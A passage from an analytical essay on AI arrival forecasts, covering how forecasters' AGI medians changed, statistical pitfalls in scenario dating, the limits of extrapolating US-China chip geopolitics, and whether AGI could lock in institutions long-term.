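|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

So the newspapers were right that both forecasters had moved their dates back by years, but they got the starting point wrong and therefore misreported the size of the change. Some of the change may just reflect that nine months had passed without AGI, as in the lognormal example.

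The older rows are rough, because the two men weren't always forecasting the same threshold (Lifland's 2060 was for transformative AI). But the gap between their dates shrank from 31 years to 3 by April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. He attributes one of his revisions partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two had reached their dates independently.

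Then, in April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than the five and a half they had previously assumed. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his estimated pace.

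In August the forecast dates moved slightly earlier. AI Futures Project's three methods, which use time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the group concedes that its forecasters may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs.

From January 2024 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by about four years, while the 80% interval that Ord reports is more than 20 years wide. A reader who followed only the headlines would have learned about small shifts in the median but almost nothing about how wide the range is.

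### Adding up the likeliest steps

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and rewritten the same way. Kokotajlo also worked forward like this in 2021. The method tempts writers to choose the most likely event at each step, and those who do will usually date the arrival of transformative AI too early.

Suppose today's AI is ten steps from the threshold. Each step has a 75% chance of taking 3 months and a 25% chance of taking 12, independently of the others. A writer who assumes the likelier duration for every step gets a total of 30 months.

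| Steps that take 12 months | Total time | Probability | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 months | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 39 months | 19% | 24% |
| 2 | 48 months | 28% | 53% |
| 3 | 57 months | 25% | 78% |
| 4 or more | 66 months or more | 22% | 100% |

The 30-month path is the most likely single path, with a probability of $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, at least three times that of any other. But there are ten ways for exactly one step to run late and 45 ways for two, and together these are much more likely than no delays. The median total and the most likely total are both 48 months, so adding up the most likely duration of each step doesn't give the most likely total.

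The gap depends on the steps being independent. If one cause, such as a chip shortage, would slow all ten together, there is a 75% chance that they are all fast, and the median is 30 months after all. Real delays are probably somewhere in between, since a chip shortage would hold up many steps but a bug that ruins a training run might hold up just one.

Picking the most likely event at each step can also make a story too slow. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome month by month never includes it, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is $1-0.97^{24}$, or about 52%. If the event is a breakthrough in algorithms, leaving it out makes the arrival date later. *AI 2027* therefore includes some developments that were individually unlikely. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says it probably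 should have included more, although critics can point to each one as improbable.

The date in *AI 2027* came from Kokotajlo's median, not from adding up likely steps, so this mistake doesn't explain why its year was early. The mistake is a greater risk for writers who start without a date and derive one from the plot.

### Medians for different thresholds

Two medians are comparable only if they are for the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that produced both the 2047 median for machines outperforming humans at every task and the 2116 median for full automation of labour. The researchers also gave a 10% chance of the first by 2027 and of the second by 2037. A writer who quotes only "2047" leaves out the 10% chance of arrival by 2027, which would matter a lot to anyone deciding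 what to do now.

A newer survey in the same series gives earlier dates. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the research group AI Impacts asked researchers the questions in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey in 2016. The median date for the automation of all occupations was 2098.

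That leaves a gap of 56 years between the two milestones, down from 69. The gap is odd because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. According to Portfolio, the question asked when every occupation *could* be automated, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the gap. Respondents may have had adoption in mind anyway, or the word "occupation" may have made them think of nurses and judges while "task" made them think of benchmarks. The survey researchers say the reason isn't clear, and until it is, a scenario that relies on either date depends partly on how the question was worded.

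The new dates have their own weaknesses. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited responded, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. The survey drew on researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and its authors think it probably underrepresents people at frontier companies, who now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they predate most of the models in the previous sections.

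Forecasting platforms update continuously, but their thresholds also vary. Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* had collected more than 1,500 forecasts by early 2025. The median was October 2027, with a 25% chance by December 2025 and 75% by March 2032. The upper quartile was 53 months after the median and the lower quartile 22 months before it, so this forecast also has a long right tail.

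In June 2026, the Metaculus median for the same question was June 2028. In another reading from about that summer, the date was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the first "general" one, Metaculus's more demanding threshold. The two thresholds are more than three years apart in that reading, and the two readings for the weaker threshold differ by almost ten months.

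### Medians with a condition attached

Some median dates apply only if transformative AI arrives at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

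This implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because the 50% chance by that year assumes that AGI happens at all, which has an 80% chance ($0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$). The figure rises to 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is between those years, perhaps in 2057 or 2058. These figures are approximate, because combining the medians of a group's answers doesn't give exactly the same result as combining each person's answers first and then taking the median.

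The definition of AGI is also demanding. The system must be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast date is when most of the panel agrees that such a system exists, which could be well after somebody has built it.

There is some reason to think these experts underestimate how fast AI will progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would do 3.4-hour software tasks at 80% reliability. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do 3.1-hour tasks at that reliability. The year-end forecast had nearly come true by May, though one benchmark isn't much evidence about the 2050s.

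Other well-known dates depend on conditions that people tend to leave out. AI Futures Project's forecasts don't account for deliberate slowdowns. The 2047 median is conditional on science continuing without disruption, so a writer who thinks a war over Taiwan is fairly likely can't use it without adjusting it.

### Models that run on median inputs

Modellers can calculate a median date in two ways, which is another source of confusion and contributed to the bad press in January 2026. One is to set every input to its median and run the model once. The other is to draw each input at random from its distribution, run the model thousands of times, and take the median of the results. AI Futures Project warns that the two dates sometimes differ significantly.

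Suppose AI needs two breakthroughs, and researchers work on both at the same time. The waiting times are independent, and each follows the lognormal distribution from earlier, with a median of 4 years. A model that sets both inputs to their medians predicts that AI will arrive in 4 years. But the chance that both breakthroughs have happened by then is only $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$. The median time until both have happened is 8.7 years.

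Now suppose either breakthrough would be enough. With median inputs, the model still gives 4 years, but AI now has a 75% chance of arriving sooner, and the true median is 1.8 years. So a run on median inputs can give a date that is too early or too late, and readers can't tell which without knowing how the model combines its inputs.

A model's interval also leaves out uncertainty about any input the modeller holds fixed. One version of the original model behind *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of four and a half months, infinitely many doublings fit into $4.5/0.1 = 45$ months. That version therefore had AI passing *any* time horizon within 45 months, whether the coder needed to handle tasks of a month or of a million years. The forecasters varied the length of the first doubling but initially used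 the same 10% in every simulation. After a critic worked through the code and objected, Lifland let that figure vary too.

Forecasters therefore adjust their models' dates, which adds a third kind of date. In January 2026, Lifland's overall median for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than his model's, because he allowed for mistakes in the model. His median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out AI that automates hardware research and the wider economy. In August, Halstead adjusted the model's forecast mostly to widen the range. He lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, AI Futures Project reports.

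### A wide range or a single year

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have *broad* timelines, and that the debate between short and long timelines is mostly the wrong one to have. Well-informed people have disagreed about arrival dates for years. Someone with a narrow range would have to be almost sure that they see the matter more clearly than equally capable people from other fields, but in a typical disagreement between peers, each is wrong about half the time.

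Ord adds that the experts' ranges are broad and overlap a good deal. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, three forecasters with very different medians, estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their distributions had the same basic shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach. Since then, Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

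Broad ranges make some public disagreements look smaller. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that it will more likely take 10 or 20. Both are right on Ord's distribution. The first person focuses on early arrival because it would matter so much, while the second focuses on later arrival because it is more likely.

Ord also objects to single dates because he thinks most people take a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that the prediction failed, though academics may expect them to take it as a median. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, and worries that people will dismiss the wider concern about AI along with the date. If a policymaker heard Kokotajlo's whole distribution and concluded that Kokotajlo had no idea when AI would arrive, Ord would consider that a better summary than "four years."

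This seems right about communication, but the argument from disagreement only supports giving other experts' views some weight and doesn't settle how much. One forecaster who responded to Ord gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and says that deferring to others widens his range only a little. Averaging forecasts can also produce a median date when hardly any expert expects AI to arrive. If half the experts expect it around 2029 and the other half around 2050, the pooled median could fall near 2040.

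A very broad range is also hard to prove wrong. Ord's interval includes both 2030 and 2110. It may accurately describe what he knows, but people alive today are unlikely to learn much about his judgement by waiting to see when transformative AI arrives.

Defenders of single dates say they make a forecast easier to test and discuss. *AI 2027* makes specific predictions so that people can check years later who was right. Lifland says a concrete story gives others something to start from, because they can identify the event they don't believe in. It also reaches people who would never finish an abstract argument. A story has to be set in a particular year, because the president, the leading companies and the alliances all depend on when it happens.

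The arrival date isn't a very good test of a forecast. If Kokotajlo gives a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, neither an arrival by then nor its absence would show that he was wrong. People can check the predicted path, including how much companies spend on chips and how well their models code, and they can start long before the final year.

A forecaster can give more than one number and still be brief. One reader suggested the quartiles and the median, as American colleges do with applicants' test scores. For the lognormal example, these are 18 months, 4 years and 10.5 years. Another reader doubted that his friends would understand even that. Ord proposed telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think arrival before 2040 is probable. This is short enough for a headline and gives a fair idea of the range.

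Readers also argued about whether *AI 2027* should have used a later year. One thought that 2029 or 2030 would have kept the story relevant for longer and made its authors look less foolish if nothing dramatic happened in 2027. Another replied that it is prudent to warn people about a serious danger even if the chance of it coming that soon is below 50%. That is a good reason to write about an early year, just as people prepare for floods that probably won't happen.

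## How far today's geopolitics can be carried forward

A scenario about transformative AI needs a date, and writers often use the median year from a forecast. They then describe that year much like the present, with the United States and China as the two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic leading the industry, and Taiwan making the best chips. A median alone doesn't show how wide the forecast is. Using today's politics adds a second forecast, usually unstated, that the powers, firms and rivalries of 2026 will still be in place.

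| Arrival date | Years after 2026 | A year equally far in the past | US presidential elections in between | Age of American chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 2024 | None before November 2028 | 6 years |
| 2035 | 9 | 2017 | 2 | 13 years |
| 2050 | 24 | 2002 | 6 | 28 years |

The third column can be used as a rough test. Setting a story in 2050 with today's politics is like writing in 2002 about a 2026 that still has the politics of 2002.

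### From 2002, 2017 and 2024 to 2026

A writer who predicted the world of 2026 by carrying 2002 forward would have got some things wrong and others right. In 2002, the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and preparing to invade Iraq. NATO had just set up a council for working with Russia. China had recently joined the World Trade Organization, and its economy was less than a seventh the size of America's. Nvidia sold graphics chips for computer games, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek didn't exist. The writer would have described a United States preoccupied with terrorism, on fairly good terms with Russia and far ahead of China. But the writer would have been right to expect that Taiwan's status would still be in dispute, that TSMC would still be the largest contract chipmaker, and that the United States would still have the world's largest economy.

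Ord similarly argues that the world could look very different if transformative AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2028. In 2028, he expects a familiar world, probably with the same American president, major players and main technologies. By 2035, different companies may lead, perhaps because an investment bubble burst and ruined the firms that had expanded first. China may have invaded Taiwan. AI may have pushed unemployment above 10%, and the public may support regulation that no legislature would consider today. The past nine years brought the invasion of Ukraine, a pandemic and a more isolated United States, and Ord sees no reason to expect less change in the next nine.

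He gives no probabilities for these events, so his argument mainly shows that a writer can't assume they won't happen. He attributes the difference between 2026 and 2035 partly to predictable trends and partly to chance. In the simplest model of chance, a random walk, uncertainty grows with the square root of time. It would be about twice as large after nine years as after two ($\sqrt{9/2} \approx 2.1$), and about three and a half times as large after 24. On this model, 2050 is much harder to describe than 2028, but a good deal of the uncertainty is already present by 2028.

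US policy on AI chips has changed repeatedly since the autumn of 2024. At that time, the Biden administration was writing a rule to ration the chips among most of the world's countries, and DeepSeek's breakthrough was still a few months away. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025. It had stopped Nvidia from selling a weakened chip to China that April, but in July it decided to allow the sales, and in December it said that approved Chinese customers could buy a much better chip, the H200, if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. In September 2026, Axios reported that the US and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. A scenario for 2028 that assumes "current" policy toward China therefore needs to include the date of that policy.

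### How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

Defence planners have long struggled with this problem. In *Planning for Uncertainty*, Rumsfeld recalls that as defence secretary in 2001, during a Pentagon strategy review, he sent President Bush a memo by an official named Lin Wells. To show how unpredictable relations between great powers are, Wells asked readers to imagine making security policy for the world's greatest power in 1900.

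The US Joint Forces Command later wrote a list on the same pattern, which Richard Danzig, then chairman of a Washington think tank, quotes in *Driving in the Dark* (2011). In 1900, a strategist for the leading power was British and worried about France. By 1910, France was an ally and Germany was the enemy. By 1920, Britain had defeated Germany and was in a naval race with the United States and Japan, both of which had fought on its side. Global Dashboard's *Think you have a tough job?* continues the list to 1930, when British planners assumed there would be no war for ten years, but Britain was at war with Germany nine years later.

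In May 2001, Rumsfeld also gave legislators a paper listing events that policymakers had failed to foresee a decade ahead. According to the Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, the list included the Great Depression, the Korean War and the collapse of communism. Four months later, terrorists based in Afghanistan attacked the United States.

These lists contain only surprises and leave out what stayed the same. Britain was an island throughout the period, and the United States had the largest national economy in both 1900 and 2000. A fair test has to use forecasts that people made in advance, including those that predicted no change.

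The US National Intelligence Council has published such forecasts, called Global Trends, since the 1990s. Treverton, who chaired the council during Barack Obama's second term, writes that hardly any secret information helps when looking more than about a year ahead. Defense One (2020) reviewed the council's 2004 report on the world of 2020 and found that the analysts had got plenty wrong but a lot at least partly right.

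The council also commissioned an academic review of its first four editions. In *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the council reports that its forecasters had assumed in those editions that the United States would stay at the centre of the international system. These were professionals whose work goes to every new president, and they took nearly the same shortcut as AI scenario writers. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Shaping the world of 2030*, the council also admitted paying too little attention to new ideologies. The council says in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* that earlier editions included pandemic scenarios, but that it hadn't grasped how much disruption a pandemic could cause.

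The review found overall that past editions had foreseen the direction of change but underestimated its speed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*. If AI scenario writers share this bias, the trends they include will have gone further by 2035 than they expect. But vague forecasts can easily be judged right about direction, and Open Philanthropy notes that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. The council also got some directions wrong. In its 1997 edition, quoted by the Washington Examiner, it confidently predicted "the transformation of North Korea" over the following 15 years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the ruling family is still in power.

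### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The best evidence comes from a study that asked precise questions and collected numerical answers. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the forecasts.

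They chose two subjects that change slowly. One was whether a country would declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test explosion. The other was whether its borders would change, through secession, force or negotiation. To avoid making the task too easy, they left out countries such as Iceland, where change was hard to imagine. Over 25 years, nuclear status changed in 5 of 42 cases, or 12%, and borders in 9 of 40, or 23%.

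The researchers measured error by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. On borders, the specialists did slightly worse, at 0.097 against 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance.

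In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock and his colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate for later dates, but that the size of the drop varied by subject. They measured accuracy by how often a case in which the event happened had received a higher forecast than a case in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. On nuclear questions, specialists fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

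The averages for individual countries show where the specialists did better.

| Country | Declared nuclear weapons? | Specialists' 25-year forecast | Generalists' 25-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |

One explanation, which Tetlock and colleagues take from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, is that nuclear proliferation has more regular causes than border changes do. A government needs certain materials, skills and money, and it has to want the bomb more than it fears sanctions. Borders change for reasons that differ from case to case, so knowing a lot about secession in Spain doesn't help much in predicting it in Sudan.

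If that is right, it may be easier to forecast, for example, which countries could afford to train a frontier model in 2040 than which of them will be allies. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because the physics of enriching uranium hardly changed between 1988 and 2022, while the requirements for building frontier AI have changed within a few years.

The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. The successful nuclear forecasts concerned only three countries, with Iran a near miss. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked fairly easy questions in a placid period of history. In Tetlock's earlier work, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators one to five years ahead. Scenarios about AI depend on these same things,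 which are unlikely to be easier to forecast 25 years ahead.

The study also found a mistake that matters for late arrival dates. An event with a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period has a $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%, chance of happening over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more didn't raise their later estimates enough. A scenario writer could easily make the same mistake with a war over Taiwan. At an illustrative 2% a year, the chance of war is about 4% by 2028, 17% by 2035 and 38% by 2050. Leaving the war out is reasonable in a scenario for 2028, but in one for 2050 it ignores an event with a more than one-in-three chance of having happened.

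### Which inputs last

*Global Trends 2040* distinguishes "structural forces," which existing data can help forecast, from "emerging dynamics," which are less certain. Scenario writers can similarly ask how long each input is likely to hold. The last column below is a rough judgement based on the record.

| Input | How fast it changes | How far to carry it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | Hardly at all | To 2050 |
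| Population | Slowly and fairly predictably | To 2050, using projections |
| Industrial capacity | Over a decade or more | To 2035, following the trend |
| Borders and nuclear status | In 12% to 23% of doubtful cases over 25 years | To 2035, with exceptions |
| Alliances | Sometimes within a decade | To 2028 |
| Political leaders | At elections, coups and deaths | To the next election |
| Leading AI firms | Within months or a few years | To 2028 at most |
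| Regulation and export policy | Within months | Only as a stated assumption |

Population is predictable because most of the people who will be adults in 20 years have already been born. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only about 4% too high.

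Industrial capacity changes slowly from year to year, since factories take years to build and suppliers gather around them, but over 24 years the changes add up. China made less than a tenth of the world's manufactured goods in the early 2000s and makes more than a quarter now. A forecast written in 2002 would have come much closer by extending the trend in China's share than by assuming the share would stay the same. For 2050 even the trend is doubtful, because China's workforce is shrinking and robots could make that matter less.

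It is harder to predict how long alliances will last. Britain went from suspecting France to siding with it in under ten years. But NATO has lasted since 1949, and it has grown since 2004, when the US National Intelligence Council wrote that international alignments were more in flux than at any time since NATO's founding. An alliance can also formally survive after its members stop trusting one another, so a scenario that needs allied cooperation, on chip controls for example, has to assume that the allies will still be willing to cooperate, not only that their treaty will survive.

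The ranking of AI firms changes even faster, as Anthropic's quick rise and the changes of leader in late 2025 showed. A writer can reasonably assume that some American firm will be at or near the frontier in 2028, but has much less reason to say which one. For 2035, even the assumption that an American firm will be there is open to doubt.

### Chips at three dates

China can't quickly replace the factories and machines that make the best chips, but an American president can change the rules on selling those chips to China almost immediately. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The policy reversals of 2025 concerned finished chips, while restrictions on the machines that make them have been steadier.

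The most important of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and the Dutch government hasn't allowed it to sell any to China. Chinese firms have made fairly advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and produces more waste. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, partly with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced the light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

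A writer whose scenario has transformative AI arriving in 2028 can therefore assume that China will be short of home-made advanced chips. Even if the project meets its target, a first working chip is a long way from the millions that AI developers need. The number of American chips China will have bought by then is uncertain, because it depends on decisions that Washington reversed more than once in 2025. Smuggling and rented data centres abroad add to the uncertainty.

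By 2035, the controls may have had the opposite of their intended effect. Ord points out that they gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and that by then it will have had 13 years to do so. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on transformative AI arriving sooner. So the same policy could give America an advantage in 2028 and help remove it by 2035, much as in the slow branch of Dean's 2032 story.

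How likely this is depends on how quickly China can repeat what ASML did. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and manufacturers didn't sell chips made with the technology until 2019. China had a prototype in 2025, so it would reach the same point in 2043 at ASML's pace, or in 2034 if it took half as long. China could be faster because it knows the method works and can study existing machines, but it also has to replace hundreds of specialised suppliers, including the German firm that makes ASML's mirrors. A writer who sets a forecast in 2035 should therefore state whether China has caught up by then, since either is possible.

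A war over Taiwan could leave neither the US nor China with enough chips for a fast takeoff, and a scenario based only on which country is ahead would miss this possibility. Ord notes that an invasion could deprive the West of its largest source of chips. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, so the loss would probably do less damage in 2035 than in 2028, though it would still be severe if the newest factories remained in Taiwan.

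Almost nothing about today's controls is worth carrying forward to 2050. In the 1990s, two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, sold most of the world's lithography machines, and a strategist planning to control the supply of chips would have focused on Japan. By 2050, ASML may have lost its lead as they did, or AI may run on hardware that can be made without such machines. It is safer to assume that AI hardware will take large factories, a lot of electricity and scarce skills, and that whoever has these will have some power over everyone else.

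### When the present is the best guess

It is reasonable to extrapolate from today's geopolitics. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, a forecaster who predicted no change over 25 years would have been right 88% of the time about nuclear weapons and 77% of the time about borders, even though the researchers had picked countries where change seemed possible. The study's nuclear specialists still beat this forecast by a wide margin at 10 and 25 years, but most scenario writers aren't specialists in every subject they cover.

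Predicting change can also be less accurate than predicting none. In 1997, "North Korea will stay much as it is" would have been a better forecast than the one the National Intelligence Council published. A democratic China or a divided America in 2035 is a specific guess and probably less likely than the status quo, even if it makes a story look less naive. Readers also know today's leaders and companies, so they can follow a story about them without first learning an invented world.

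Forecasts for near dates often have little to go on except today's geopolitics. A government planning for transformative AI in 2028 has to assume roughly the institutions it has now. One forecaster who responded to Ord sees this as a reason to work mainly on early arrival, since useful plans are easier to make for a world that has changed less. He also thinks work aimed at early dates transfers fairly well to later ones. Ord partly disagrees. He thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as starting a research field, and he recommends less enthusiasm for plans tailored to the details of today's world.

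Assuming no change is easiest to defend for one input at a time. "No change" was the best single guess for a typical border, but nine of the 40 changed. If each border independently had a 77.5% chance of staying the same, the chance that all 40 would is $0.775^{40}$, or about one in 27,000. Real border changes cluster, as they did around Russia and Ethiopia, so the true chance would be higher, though still small. Similarly, a story that keeps every leader, firm, law and alliance of 2026 in place until 2035 is almost certainly wrong somewhere, even though the status quo is probably the best guess for each of them separately.

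The consequences of a wrong forecast matter too. Danzig describes how the Pentagon designed armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then had to use them in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Abrams tank burned a lot of fuel in places where it was hard to deliver, and armoured personnel carriers were especially vulnerable to roadside bombs. The Soviet Union may well have been the most likely enemy when design began. Danzig advises planners to keep forecasting but to buy equipment that can adapt when the forecast fails. He also warns that planning for several scenarios won't prevent surprises, since the real future may not be among them.

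### Politics that AI changes before it arrives

AI is already changing the relations between the United States and China that forecasters extrapolate, because both governments are reacting to it. This section has so far treated political change as separate from AI. The US government imposed its first chip controls nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, largely because it thought AI would strengthen China's armed forces. China's lithography programme is partly a response to those controls. The 2026 dialogue is a response to AI systems that both governments expect but nobody has yet built.

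The economic effects could be larger. AI could put many people out of work before it becomes transformative, and Ord thinks public feeling about it could be very strong by 2035. Voters who had lost their jobs to AI might elect a government that taxes it heavily, bans some uses or nationalises the companies. They might also blame foreign competitors. Either would change who controls AI when it becomes transformative. None of the long-range forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s had to account for a technology that could affect so many of the other inputs at once.

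For this reason, a late arrival date isn't enough to describe the world around it. If transformative AI arrived in 2035 after nine years of steady progress, governments, armies and employers would have spent those years adapting to ever better systems. If instead investors lost interest in 2028 and a small group made a breakthrough seven years later, today's leading firms could be bankrupt by then, and few politicians would be paying attention.

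The reasons for a delay also change the odds of everything else. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war over Taiwan in the next few years. Suppose too that AI has an 80% chance of arriving after 2033 if there is a war, because of the damage to the chip supply, and a 40% chance if there isn't. The chance that there was a war, given that AI arrives late, is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 33\%$$

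The numbers are invented, but if a war would delay AI, then a war is more likely in a story where AI arrives late. A writer who moves AI's arrival from 2028 to 2035 and changes nothing else therefore leaves out both seven years of ordinary politics and whatever caused the delay. Some of the likeliest causes, such as a war, a financial crash or a treaty, would themselves have changed relations between the United States and China.

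## Which early conditions last into the long run

A war over Taiwan could decide which country builds transformative AI first and still make little difference to life in 2140, because later wars, revolutions and inventions might have undone whatever the first developer set up. In that case, assumptions about who builds AI, how fast and when would matter only for forecasting the transition. If the first developer's choices last, those assumptions also matter a good deal for forecasting the world afterwards.

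Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, responds to the view that the effects of almost anything we do now will eventually "wash out." An event matters in the long run only if it could have gone another way and its effects last. For example, if every likely first developer would end up creating the same kind of government, it wouldn't matter who came first, even if that government lasted forever.

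A strong form of this persistence is usually called lock-in. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, counts a feature of the future as locked in once most of the uncertainty about it has gone and only a few possibilities remain likely. A locked-in feature can still involve change. For example, a country could be locked in to holding elections without anybody knowing who will win them.

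### How AI could preserve a set of goals

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years. They assume that AGI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. To last that long, an institution would have to preserve its goals exactly, keep pursuing them, and protect itself from anyone who wanted to stop it.

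Preserving goals is hard today because a written constitution records little of what its founders thought, so later judges have to guess how it applies to things they never imagined. With AGI, founders could spend years discussing difficult cases with an AI and then store it, so that later generations could ask it about new ones. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

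Copying errors wouldn't gradually distort the stored goals, because the institution could keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of going wrong in a century. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

and with five copies it is about 0.001%. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them on different continents.

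To pursue those goals, the institution needs staff who share them. Human staff grow old, die and have ambitions of their own. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that the replacement of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't age, and they could take over the work of officials, police and soldiers. But somebody would first have to solve the alignment problem, at least for AI of roughly human ability. That problem would be easier for a dominant institution than it is for today's companies, because the institution could ban competing systems and then use slow and expensive methods to check its own.

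Protecting the institution against natural disasters looks fairly easy. By one estimate, the chance of a natural catastrophe ending civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 per century, and AI systems with nuclear power could keep running through years of darkness after an asteroid impact. Protecting it against people would require surveillance. At 2022 prices, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so an AI guard for one person would have cost about $88,000 a year, far too much to provide one for everybody. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and another decade of similar declines would cut the cost to between $300 and $15,000 a year. The institution could probably manage with much less surveillance than a guard for every person, as long as it could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising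 a rival army or leaving for space.

Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storage and protection solid but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build one. Their work fills part of a gap that Holden Karnofsky had acknowledged in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. He named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important ever, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy."

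### Which steps need one dominant actor

Any country with AGI could store its goals and staff its government with loyal AI, whatever its neighbours did. Only protection against outsiders seems to require dominance, but MacAskill describes two substitutes for it.

A treaty enforced by AI is one early condition that could last. Two governments could jointly train an AI to uphold their agreement, then make sure every military and police AI in both countries obeys it. Each would have to inspect the other's systems well enough to know what they would do in a crisis, which nobody can do now. If that became possible, a treaty could bind later governments as well as the ones that signed it.

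The other is a world in which defence is much easier than attack. Weak states could then hold their territory against strong ones, and the original division of land and resources could last indefinitely. In the past, such periods have ended when attackers found a way through castle walls or trench lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper to build than to stop. The case for a lasting defensive advantage is better in space, where an attacker would have to cross light years, but this would help preserve a balance of power on Earth only if the rivals survived long enough to settle other stars.

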